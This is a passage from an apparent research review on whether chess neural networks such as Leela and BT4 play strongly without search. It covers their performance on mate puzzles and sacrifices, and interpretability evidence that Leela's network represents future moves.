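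In a slow game, a human grandmaster can spend two hours calculating variations, while a policy network computes the same answer however much time it has. Blitz therefore hides much of the disadvantage of playing without search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours for a game, and they prefer the word "master" for this reason.

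The "grandmaster-level" label is also uncertain for BT4. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of the network's internals, reports that the bare policy won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. Five games are too few to distinguish a grandmaster from an ordinary master with much confidence. If the human was rated exactly 2100 and we again ignore draws, a player rated 2500 would win all five about 62% of the time, and one rated 2300 would do so about 25% of the time.

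The evidence supports at least master strength in fast games, and probably more. It is unknown whether any bare network could compete evenly with grandmasters in slow games, but a few dozen such games would provide much of the answer.

### Search during training and search during play

If a policy trained on the results of search plays well without it, search may be useful mainly for training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, using MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of a game and uses it to search. They ran it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated control problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and 9-by-9 Go.

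Scores for each task are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the complete MuZero gets 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training, and not at all when acting, reached a median of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to compute the training targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both raised the median to 90.3%, although the agent still acted without search in the final test. Searching in the test as well added the remaining 9.7 points.

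So most of the benefit of search came during training. The comparison is slightly lopsided, because no version used search only in the final test, where it might have helped a badly trained network more. There were also two exceptions to the median result: searching while acting was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright. Hamrick and colleagues did not test chess, but its drop of several hundred Elo without search makes it similar to Go.

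Deep search was often unnecessary even for training. Searches limited to two steps still produced reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go. This fits the earlier twelve-ply example, in which the network gradually learned about a distant payoff from repeated short searches.

In Sokoban, unlike in chess, the equivalent of one-ply value play, with five possible actions to compare, did much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to bad value estimates for actions that the policy rarely takes, since the value network had little training on the positions that followed them. The same problem could affect sacrifices in chess, which the policy may also rate as unlikely. On average, though, Leela and AlphaZero play better with one-ply value play than by following the policy, so their value networks must evaluate unusual moves reasonably well.

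More search did not always help MuZero. With 625 rounds, far more than in training, the median score fell by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in its learned model built up. Chess and Go programs search with the exact rules and do not have this problem.

### Good judgement can hide a lack of foresight

A rating averages over whole games, and most moves require no sacrifice. Suppose a network matches its opponent except that it can never find a deep winning sacrifice. If it gets such a chance once in ten games, and each miss turns a win into a draw, it loses 0.05 points per game. That lowers its rating by about 35 Elo, which is within the margin of error of Monroe and colleagues' tournament. Slightly better judgement in quiet positions could make up the loss, and then the weakness would not show in its rating.

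The results of Ruoss and colleagues show something like this trade-off. Leela's policy without search finished within seven points of DeepMind's 270M transformer in the tournament but failed about two and a half times as many puzzles, so it presumably made up for its weaker tactics in other parts of the game. Miłosz and colleagues found a more extreme case. Training a network on puzzles alone made it better at tactics but about 260 Elo weaker in games.

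A network's willingness to sacrifice is not evidence of foresight either. Badanin's network accepts written instructions about style, and he told it to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material for the initiative. Under this instruction, the final version's rating against Stockfish fell from 1797 to 1647. Its average error per move, as measured by an engine, grew from 2.2 to 2.8 pawns, and it gave check hardly more often than before. Badanin cautions that such a drop doesn't show whether the network was following the instruction to attack or just playing badly. In the human training games with sacrifices, however, he found that the players who made them won 53.8% of the time. Those players had presumably chosen moments when the sacrifice worked. The network learned to give up material when told to, but apparently did not learn to recognise those moments.

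## Performance on positions where the payoff comes several moves later

A network can have a high rating and still regularly miss deep sacrifices. To test its foresight, researchers need positions with a payoff at a known distance. Forced mates suit this best, because a mate in N ends on ply 2N − 1 against the best defence and software can check every step. Many, but not all, forced mates begin with a sacrifice, so these tests measure how well a network plays when the payoff is delayed more than how readily it gives up material.

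### Forced mates in one to five moves

Miłosz and colleagues tested the policy of BT4, the large Leela transformer, on Lichess puzzles grouped by the length of the mate. They used 20,000 positions for each length from one to four moves, taken from the suite built for *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, and all 4,465 Lichess puzzles with a mate in exactly five. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the network's top choice at every turn was one of the moves that preserved the mate.

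| Mate in | Plies to mate | Puzzles solved | First move right (estimate) | Chance of sampling the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.915 |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 0.819 |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 0.615 |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83.3% | 0.344 |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75.2% | 0.161 |

A mate in five takes five correct moves, so the solve rate would fall with length even if every move were equally hard. The fourth column is meant to remove this effect by estimating how often the network gets the first move right. After a correct first move and the best defence, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the network solves these positions as often as the mate-in-four puzzles, its solve rate for mates in five is the share of correct first moves times 77.2%. Dividing 58.0 by 77.2 gives a share of 75.2%, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

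By this estimate, the network gets the first move wrong about 1% of the time when mate is three plies away and 25% of the time when it is nine plies away. So the network does worse on longer puzzles partly because they offer more chances to go wrong, and partly because it is less accurate when the payoff is further away. A cruder check supports this. If all moves were equally hard, a network that solves 58% of the mates in five would get each move right 89.7% of the time and solve only about 80% of the mates in two, but this network solves 98.8% of them.

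The estimate is accurate only if the positions after the first move are about as hard as the puzzles in the shorter suite, and they may not be. The network probably finds the first move more often in easier puzzles, which it would also finish more often than average. In that case the true first-move rates are lower than the table suggests. But the last four moves of a mate in five could also be harder than a typical mate in four, which would make the true rates higher. Sampling error is smaller, at about two points either way for the 75.2%.

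The network can also fail a puzzle with a move that still wins. It fails if it wins the queen instead of continuing the mate, and probably also if it chooses a slower mate. Its training does little to favor the fastest win. Some failures are therefore presumably harmless, especially in the longer puzzles, but Miłosz and colleagues do not say how many.

The network could get the first move right 75% of the time without looking nine plies ahead that often. Many mating attacks start with a check, and a position usually offers only a few checks, so a simple rule for choosing among them might do fairly well. It would help to know how often such a rule finds the first move at each length.

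### A second measurement that disagrees on mate in five

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports its own results for the same version of BT4: 99.6, 97.0, 89.0, 77.6 and 70.7% for mates in one to five. The two measurements nearly agree on mates in four but differ by almost thirteen points on mates in five. If we treat the paper's figures as solve rates for whole puzzles and again divide each by the rate for the next shorter mate, the first-move estimates for mates in two to five are 97.4, 91.8, 87.2 and 91.1%, so the decline would stop at mate in four.

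The difference between the studies' mate-in-five puzzles makes the gap in scores harder to explain. The earlier study sampled 5,000 positions from Lichess's mate-in-five category, which also includes longer mates. Miłosz and colleagues removed those longer mates. Including them should have lowered the earlier study's score, but that score is higher.

Scoring may explain the gap, but the earlier study does not state its scoring rule. If it scored only the first move of each puzzle, its figures should be compared with the first-move estimates in the table. They are 0.3 to 5.7 points lower than those estimates, which could happen if the study accepted only the one listed solution. These assumptions are guesses, but they would make the two sets of results roughly consistent. Both sets show a clear decline from mate in one to mate in four, and the result for mate in five is the least certain.

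BT4 can miss even a mate in one. In one position from the same study, White can mate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% but gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8%, so it plays the pawn capture.

### Most missed moves are near misses

The last column of the table gives the chance of playing the whole solution if the program picks each move at random according to the policy's probabilities, instead of always playing the top move. This chance falls from 0.915 for a mate in one to 0.161 for a mate in five. These figures are geometric means, so a single solution with a probability near zero lowers them sharply. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives a typical first-move probability of 0.90 for a mate in two, 0.75 for a mate in three, 0.56 for a mate in four and 0.47 for a mate in five.

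These probabilities are lower than the network's accuracy partly because the policy learned to copy searches, which spread their visits over several moves. Miłosz and colleagues show an endgame in which only one of 24 legal moves gives mate. The policy assigns 68.7% to that move and 26.6% to a check that does not mate. It plays the mate if it picks its most probable move, but would miss it almost a third of the time if it sampled from these probabilities.

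Even when the network gets a position wrong, it usually gives the right move a fair probability. Miłosz and colleagues ran the policy on 100,000 Lichess puzzles of all kinds, which contain 231,739 positions where the solver must move. The policy chose the wrong move in 6,840 of them, or 3%. The correct move was its second choice in 71% of these errors and had a probability of at least 0.15 in about three quarters of them. Failed puzzles had only about 1.1 wrong moves each, so the network typically goes wrong at one point in a line and would play the rest correctly.

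This helps explain why even a little search adds so much strength. A search soon visits a move with a probability of 0.15 and can quickly find a payoff that is a few plies away. Solutions with very low probabilities are much rarer, and in only 390 positions was the probability below 0.05.

### Puzzles graded by difficulty

Most published puzzle results come from a set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues released and Monroe and colleagues reused. In the table, the results for AlphaZero and Leela T82 come from the first paper, and those for the other two networks come from the second.

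| Network | Policy alone | One-ply value play | 400 rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela T82 | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Leela-CNN | 82.1% | 92.5% | – |
| Leela-CF | 93.5% | 97.2% | – |

Small differences between the two papers mean little, because the same network, DeepMind's 270M transformer, scored 95.4% in one and 94.2% in the other. But in all four networks, one-ply value play cuts failures by more than half. This fits the results on mates, since the value network evaluates each position one ply closer to the payoff. The value output might also simply be better at tactics than the policy.

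Many of these puzzles are easy. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, solved 66.5% of them when given the moves of the game so far, more than AlphaZero's policy did. Monroe and colleagues consider the set close to saturated and suggest the field may need new measures.

In 2024, the Leela Chess Zero team tested its networks on 1,000 puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800 and compared the results with DeepMind's published figures. BT4's policy scored higher than DeepMind's 270M-parameter transformer, even though the transformer evaluates every legal move. On the 10,000-puzzle set, however, the transformer scored slightly higher than Leela-CF's policy. The harder puzzles may favour Leela, but the team also took DeepMind's scores from a chart instead of running both networks on the same puzzles.

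The comparison between two older Leela networks, T2 and T80, may be more informative because they share an architecture. Reinforcement learning made T80's policy considerably better than T2's on the hardest puzzles, so more training can improve a network's tactics without additional layers.

Miłosz and colleagues provide the best current figures for hard puzzles. BT4's policy solved 93.9% of their 100,000 puzzles, but only 60.0% of a separate set of 20,000 rated 2400 or higher. In the larger set, the puzzles it solved had an average rating of 1429 and those it failed averaged 2190, so puzzles that are hard for people tend to be hard for the network. But the ratings do not measure depth, so the drop to 60% does not show how much of the difficulty comes from delayed payoff.

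### Easy sacrifices that the network misses

Some of the network's failures would surprise a human player. Miłosz and colleagues illustrate six positions that the unmodified policy got wrong and retraining fixed. In one, a queen sacrifice leads to mate in three. The puzzle is rated only 1326, so ordinary club players often solve it, but the unmodified policy ranks the sacrifice third. In another, rated 1096, the solution gives up both rooks for the queen, a loss of one point by the usual count, and the policy ranks it fifth.

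BT4's value output is highest after the winning move in both positions. The expected score is 100% after the queen sacrifice and at most 62% after the alternatives. For the exchange of two rooks for a queen, the figures are 94% and 61%. One-ply value play would therefore beat the policy's choice in both positions. The network has the information needed to evaluate the sacrifice once it is on the board, but the policy does not make full use of it when choosing the move.

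A knight sacrifice rated 2178 is harder. Stockfish gives it a 100% expected score and the alternatives 0%, but BT4's value output gives it only 3% and the alternatives 6–7%. Here the network's evaluation misses the payoff even after the first move. Miłosz and colleagues chose these six positions to show what retraining changes, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

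### What strong players saw in DeepMind's agent

Complete games include sacrifices with payoffs that puzzles don't test. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of at least National Master level to review games played by their 270M transformer. The masters described its style as aggressive and said it often sacrificed material for long-term gain. They also called it optimistic, because it tended to choose moves that gave the opponent difficult problems even when those moves were not objectively best. They thought this made it useful for preparing openings, where professionals now look for slightly inferior moves that are hard to answer.

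Some of its sacrifices were sound:

- Against a human with a blitz rating of 2145, it gave up two pawns because the opponent's bishop could not stop another from promoting. Stockfish's analysis agreed with the agent's moves.
- In another game it gave up a rook for a knight, which the masters judged a correct long-term sacrifice. The game record shows that the payoff was fairly quick by the usual count. The agent captured on move 23 and had won back the two points in pawns by move 27.
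- In a third game it sacrificed a pawn for lasting pressure, using a pin on White's back rank. This is closer to a true positional sacrifice. The game was drawn after 134 moves.

Other sacrifices were unsound. In one game, the agent gave up a knight to expose the enemy king. Stockfish's evaluation did not justify the sacrifice, but the opponent missed the narrow path to an advantage and blundered six moves later. In another, the agent captured a knight with its rook, evaluating Black as better. The masters' analysis agreed with Stockfish's evaluation that White was better, and the agent's evaluation reversed on its next move. After two more captures, White's queen gave a check that also attacked a knight, and it took the knight on the sixth ply. The agent's evaluation had apparently not accounted for this forced sequence.

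Chess engines are good at finding sequences whose payoff comes several moves later. According to Ruoss and colleagues, when their searchless agent loses to a bot, the cause is usually a single tactical blunder. In one game, it captured a pawn with a bishop and lost the bishop after a simple pawn advance. This supports their suggestion that tactical mistakes are partly why the agent's rating is much lower against bots than against people.

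The agent may overestimate the moves it plays because of how it chooses them. It scores about thirty moves with some error in each score, then plays the highest. A move is more likely to come first if its score is too high. Sacrifices are especially prone to large errors, because one detail can decide whether they win or lose. So even an agent that judged sacrifices correctly on average would play too many unsound ones. A search reduces this problem by checking the highest-scoring moves.

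The masters' comments show that a network can make sound long-term sacrifices without tree search. The paper presents selected games and does not count sound and unsound sacrifices, so the comments do not establish how often the network makes sound ones. The agent they discuss scores each candidate move separately, so the comments are only indirect evidence about a policy network.

### No systematic test of positional sacrifices

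Lichess tags some of its puzzles as sacrifices, but none of these studies reports how many of those a network solves. The Leela team's testing tool could filter puzzles by theme, but the team chose not to do this so that its test would match DeepMind's. Sandmann and colleagues describe individual sacrifices that Leela's final output drops, such as a rook sacrifice that wins a queen, but these are too few to give a solve rate.

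There is even less evidence from policy networks on long positional sacrifices. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes one case that comes close. In a complicated middlegame, White can keep an advantage only by moving a knight to e5. The move sacrifices material, opens a file for a rook, and prepares a queen check and the development of a bishop. BT4's policy ranks it first with 42.7%, whereas a strong human player might prefer to develop the bishop at once. This is a single position, chosen because the network got it right.

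Puzzles cannot easily test how a network handles payoffs that come many moves later. A puzzle needs one clearly best move and a solution that software can prove, and positional sacrifices often have neither. These requirements also mean that the payoff has to come soon. The 100,000 puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues used require an average of 2.3 moves from the solver, so a typical solution ends on about the fourth ply.

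A better test could start from positions where the best move in a long engine search gives up material that the principal variation does not win back within, say, twenty plies. Researchers could then measure how much worse the policy's top move is than the best move in the engine's evaluation, and compare this loss with the loss in equally complex positions where the best move gives up nothing. A much larger loss in the first group would show a specific weakness with positional sacrifices. The test should use an engine other than Leela, such as Stockfish, because Leela's policy learned from Leela's own search.

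## Evidence that Leela's network represents future moves

Puzzle scores measure how often a network finds a delayed payoff, but not how it finds one. Jenner and colleagues examined the internal workings of one of Leela's networks while it solved difficult puzzles without search. They found that its choice of move often depends on information about the move it would play two plies later. Most of these puzzles seem to begin with a sacrifice.

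### A separate list of numbers for each square

The Leela network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A language transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Leela's network does the same for each of the 64 squares on the board. Each square's list has 768 numbers, called its *activations*. In each layer, *attention* passes information between squares, and a small network then processes each square's list separately. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last is layer 14.

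To score a move, the network uses only two of the 64 final lists, those for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (its *target square*). Any information that affects the score of the knight move to g6 must therefore reach one of that move's two squares by the end. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores future moves in a similar way. In the g6 puzzle, information about the mating rook move would be on d4 or h4, even though the rook has not moved yet. This guess gave them specific squares to examine, which they would not have had if the network kept the whole board in a single list.

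### Puzzles that a weak network cannot solve

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions last at least three plies. They discarded those that a tiny network could solve. They also kept only puzzles where Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the solver's moves and the tiny network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply. Each remaining puzzle therefore has one predictable continuation, so the researchers know which future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed every filter.

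In a forum post about the work, Jenner explains why the team used the tiny network. Their early experiments on ordinary puzzles gave noisy results with mostly small effects, probably because simple patterns were enough to solve many of the puzzles. The results became cleaner once the team removed the puzzles the tiny network could solve. According to the paper, the team set the thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not tune them to the results. But the team seems to have decided to filter this way after getting the noisy results, so the effect sizes apply to hard tactical puzzles and not to chess in general.

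The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, from 47% to 83%. This is mostly because the solver sacrifices a piece there and the opponent takes it, as on g6. The effects are generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some parts of the network may specialise in sacrifices. The difference may also arise because a sacrifice has little value apart from what follows it, while other good moves often have several advantages.

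### Swapping in activations from an altered board

*Activation patching* tests whether a network's output depends on a particular part of its internal state. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on the original puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, where that move no longer works, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but in one layer replace one square's activations with the saved ones. Then let the remaining layers run as usual.

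If the probability of the right move falls, then at that layer the square held information the network needed about the altered detail. The researchers repeat this test for every square and layer.

The altered board must differ subtly, or patching almost any square would do damage. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original solution fell below 10% while the tiny network rated that move hardly any lower. This excludes obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the target square. They also excluded changes that clearly improved the solver's position, because an even better move might then replace the original solution. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the tiny network's move probabilities least.

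In the g6 puzzle, the two boards differ on h6, where an extra pawn would shield the black king from a rook on h4. Patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 has the largest effect in the late layers. The effects at h6 and g6 are expected, since the boards differ on h6 and g6 feeds directly into the move's score. Neither reason applies to h4, which matters only because the rook will move there.

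This pattern holds across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured effects in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the target square of the third ply in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. Among the other squares, excluding the altered squares and the target square of the first ply, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The table converts both figures into probabilities, along with a drop of 1.5, which the paper uses as a benchmark in later experiments.

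| Drop in log-odds | Right move starts at 50% | Right move starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

An average drop of 1.88 does not always change the chosen move, because a correct move that starts above about 87% still has more than half the probability afterward.

The effect also varies widely between puzzles, which the average does not show. In Filan's podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner says that the team's interventions have practically no effect in some puzzles, while in others a very small intervention cuts a probability of 50% or 60% to about 10%. The team looked at some of the unaffected puzzles and could explain many of them, but he accepts that this may not convince readers.

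The opponent's reply, on the second ply, does not show a similar effect, and Jenner and colleagues are not sure why. The reply may be too obvious to matter much. The test may also be unable to detect its effect, because if the network no longer represents that Black can take the knight, the knight move looks no worse.

### Attention between the squares of different moves

For the rook move to influence the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to g6. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. For each square, a head sets 64 weights that determine how much information the square receives from each square on the board. A head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and the network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million in total. The network recomputes these weights for each position.

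Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the target square of the third ply to the target square of the first, which is from h4 to g6 in the example. If the largest weight were in a random place, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

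They then *ablated* (removed) this connection by setting its weight to zero. This lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The timing also fits the patching results, in which the third ply's target square matters in layers 10 and 11 and the first ply's target square matters most after layer 12.

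In most puzzles, however, removing the connection lowered the log-odds by less than 1.5. Either other connections also carry the information, or the network's output does not depend on it there. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two plies land on different squares, the result reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the one. Jenner and colleagues think that L12H12 may do something else in those positions. The head is therefore good evidence of look-ahead only in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

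Other heads match the way a particular piece moves. In a "knight head", each square receives information mostly from squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues inspected the weights by hand and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly across the layers. They left out kings, which rarely make the first move in these puzzles, and pawns, which seem to have separate heads for moves and captures. They found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect the network combines rook and bishop heads instead.

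The network could use these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues took the square that a piece will move to on the third ply and blocked information from leaving it through that piece's heads. If a rook will move to h4, for example, they set to zero every weight in the rook heads that carries information out of h4, except to the square the rook comes from. The network can still represent the rook move, but it should have trouble working out what the rook would attack from h4. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third ply, so that the move still had consequences to work out.

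In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is probably the best evidence against very narrow patterns. The rook heads matter at the target square and the bishop heads do not, even though there is usually no rook there yet. The same heads also serve in thousands of different positions. They must have simpler uses as well. Jenner and colleagues do not think these heads and L12H12 fully explain how the network looks ahead.

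The team repeated the experiments with the network's value output and got similar results. Removing the contribution of L12H12 lowered the log-odds of a win by 0.49, which would reduce a 50% chance to 38%. The policy and value outputs share almost all their layers, so the two sets of results are not independent. Still, the value results suggest that information about the future move affects the network's estimate of who is winning, as well as its ranking of moves.

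### Reading the third ply with a probe

The patching and ablation experiments show that the third ply's target square matters, but not that the network represents which square it is. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from the network's activations. They modelled it on L12H12, which also compares pairs of squares. Apart from a constant, its score for square y is

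score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

Here h_y is the list of activations for square y, and h_t is the list for the first ply's target square, which the probe is given. The learned matrices U and V each reduce a list of 768 numbers to 32, and the dot means multiplying the two shorter lists entry by entry and adding the results. The probe predicts that the square with the highest score is the third ply's target. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from.

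The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked after layer 12, where the probe found the right target square in 92% of puzzles. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. It reached only 15%, compared with 1.6% for random guessing, so the probe cannot work out the move by itself from a random transformation of the board position.

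Despite this control, the probe might infer a likely follow-up that the network never computes. A trained network's activations contain a lot of information about the current position that a random network's activations lack, such as which pieces guard which squares, and the probe could combine this information with the first ply's target square.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a stricter control on a different kind of network, an image generator that plays chess by drawing its move on a picture of the board. The researchers trained probes on the network's activations to find the squares of the opponent's reply and the network's move after that. They compared these with probes that received a description of the board and the true first move. The probes trained on activations predicted both future moves better, so the board and first move alone do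 not explain the result for this network. A good next test would be to run a similar control on Leela, with a description that also lists attacks and defences.

A successful probe also does not prove that the network uses the information. In the interview with Filan, Jenner says that removing the direction the probe reads often makes the network play worse, but that random changes to the activations do similar damage. He would call the probe result alone "very suggestive" but hard to interpret. The patching and ablation experiments partly make up for this weakness because they show cause and effect. Connecting them to future moves takes some interpretation, which the probe result partly supports.

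### Repeating the tests and studying a newer network

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the main tests on the same network. They obtained 23,601 solved puzzles with the same filters, and their probe reached 90%. They built on the original code, so an error in that code could affect both studies. They also ran the tests on puzzles that Leela fails and found similar patterns.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* provides further evidence from BT4, the larger Leela network, using a method that does not assume where the network stores future moves. The researchers trained simpler replacements for the network's components. Each replacement describes what happens on a square using 30 active *features* out of 16,384. The researchers worked out each feature's meaning from the positions that activate it most strongly, and suppressed features to see how they influence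 the choice of move.

They applied this method to the g6 puzzle, which BT4 solves. On g6, the network represents that the h7 pawn guards the square. A group of features for rook attacks is active on h4, and features such as one in the last layer carry this information to g6, so information flows between these squares in this network too. The network therefore represents both the danger to the knight and the reason to ignore it. This result supports the earlier ones, but it comes from a single puzzle and relies on people's interpretation of the features, so it doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

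### Could a network without look-ahead produce these results?

Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, so their selection of puzzles does not undermine the claim, but it limits what the results show about ordinary play. In the comments on his post, Jenner says that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. In the interview, he guesses that some look-ahead always happens, but that heuristics often determine the move without it. In those positions, ablating look-ahead would change little, so experiments of this kind could not show whether it was there.

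The researchers used only puzzles that Leela solved because they needed to know which line to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be looking ahead along any of many wrong lines. This restriction seems reasonable, and choosing puzzles by the network's output does not guarantee that the third ply's target square will matter while the network chooses the first ply. The researchers examined only the third ply of a single line, while Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested later plies and alternative lines.

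Pattern recognition is harder to rule out. A commenter on Jenner's post argued that the methods cannot separate it from look-ahead even in principle. If the network had learned the g6 sacrifice as a pattern that requires the rook to be able to use h4 safely, it would still have to process information about h4, and patching that square would still make the knight move less likely. The choice of altered boards may strengthen this effect, because a subtle change that spoils the sacrifice will often spoil the rook move too.

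Jenner replied that Leela is probably somewhere between narrow patterns and a general algorithm, and pointed to the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms for future moves in many kinds of position. The commenter accepted that a network can have general circuits for how pieces move, but said it could still combine them into separate patterns for each tactic. The piece-movement heads are evidence against patterns tied to a few exact squares, but the more flexible patterns the commenter described could also use those heads.

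The commenter also proposed a variant of the earlier idea, which was to leave one tactical motif out of the training data. In this variant, the network would learn to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, and the motif would be missing only from the mate-prediction examples. A network that looks ahead could still recognise the mate by following its own predicted moves, while one that relies on patterns would probably miss it because it never learned to connect that motif with mate. Jenner expected the network to recognise the mate if the motif was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. Failure even on a narrow motif would be strong evidence against look-ahead, while success would be weaker evidence for it.

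The debate would be easier to settle if anyone knew the algorithm the network uses. Jenner writes in his post that he had expected evidence of look-ahead to come with understanding the network, but the evidence was surprisingly easy to find without that understanding. The experiments do not show how the network evaluates the future move, or how it combines the result with its heuristics.

A more direct test would replace the network's representation of one future move with another. If researchers swapped the rook move to h4 for a different third ply, and the network then chose a first move that prepares the new one, this would directly connect the represented move to the choice. Jenner says in the interview that his team has no such results. Their interventions can make Leela abandon the right move, but they have not made it choose a particular alternative.

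## How far ahead the network looks and whether it compares lines

The g6 puzzle ends in mate on the third ply, so the network has nothing further to represent. In longer combinations, it might also represent later plies and weigh one line against another. Cruz tested for both in the same Leela network, using mostly the same methods as Jenner and colleagues. The evidence that the network represents the fifth ply is fairly good, but the evidence for the seventh is weak. Whether the network compares lines depends on what counts as comparing.

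### Sorting puzzles by their target squares

Jenner and colleagues found much stronger effects when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Cruz therefore sorted puzzles by which plies land on the same square, numbering the squares in the order they are first used. In the g6 puzzle, the knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn takes it there (1) and the rook lands on h4 (2), so the label is 112. If Black had replied on a different square and the rook had then gone to a third, the label would be 123. In a puzzle labelled 11223, the player moves a piece to one square and loses it, does the same on a second square, and then moves to a third.

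For the third and fifth plies, Cruz used the roughly 22,000 puzzles from the original study. For the seventh, Cruz selected 2,200 puzzles that last exactly seven plies.

### The fifth and seventh plies

In most groups of five-ply puzzles, patching the fifth ply's target square makes the right first move less likely. The size of the effect depends on how the fifth ply relates to the two plies before it. In the table, A, B and C stand for the target squares of plies three, four and five.

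| Pattern | Example | What happens | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| ABC | 11234 | All three plies land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | 11233 | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

The order is the same for the third ply. It is roughly the same for the seventh, where the effects are small and the first two patterns are about equal.

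The probes are also less accurate for moves further ahead. In puzzles labelled 1123456, the probe for the seventh ply is only slightly more accurate than the same probe on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

The limit could be somewhat further out. As Cruz describes the filters, they checked only that Leela favoured the first three plies of the solution, so by the seventh it may have been following a different line. But the filter against easy puzzles was also looser for this set, allowing the small network to give the first move a probability of up to 20%, compared with 5% in the original set. Simple patterns may therefore be enough to solve more of these puzzles. As discussed earlier, the probes might also infer a likely follow-up from the board, at any distance.

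In the mate-in-four puzzles, the mating move comes on the seventh ply. BT4 finds the right first move in about 83% of them, according to the estimate from Miłosz and colleagues' results. BT4 is larger than the network Cruz studied and may look further ahead. But if its limit is similar, it must find many of these first moves with little or no representation of the mate itself. It could look three or five plies ahead and rely on learned judgement for the rest, much as a tree search uses the value network to evaluate the position at the end of each line.

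### The same heads at several distances

Attention head L12H12 carries information from the third ply's target square to the first's. Cruz found that it also carries information to the first ply's target square from the fifth's in puzzles such as 11223, and from the seventh's in a few groups, such as 1123456. Again it responds most to the AAC pattern, less to ABC, and hardly at all to ACC. If a line contains the AAC pattern twice, the later occurrence usually has the larger effect. So the head seems to respond to a pattern of squares rather than a fixed number of plies. This is some evidence for a general mechanism, because there is no reason to expect a heuristic for two-step tactics to work at four or six steps.

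The rule has exceptions. In puzzles labelled 12334, it predicts that the head will carry information from the fifth ply's square, but the head carries it from the third ply's square. In puzzles labelled 1234567, the head connects squares that no ply in the solution uses. Cruz also derived the rule from these puzzles, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the fifth ply's square to the third's. A head acts only once in a forward pass, so moving that information on to the first ply's square would require a later layer. Head L13H3, in the next layer, carries information from the third ply's square to the first's in these puzzles. Together the two heads could pass information back along the line one step at a time, as a search does, or they may just be active in the same puzzles without forming a chain. Researchers could test this by blocking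 the link in layer 12 and checking whether the link in layer 13 still carries information about the fifth ply.

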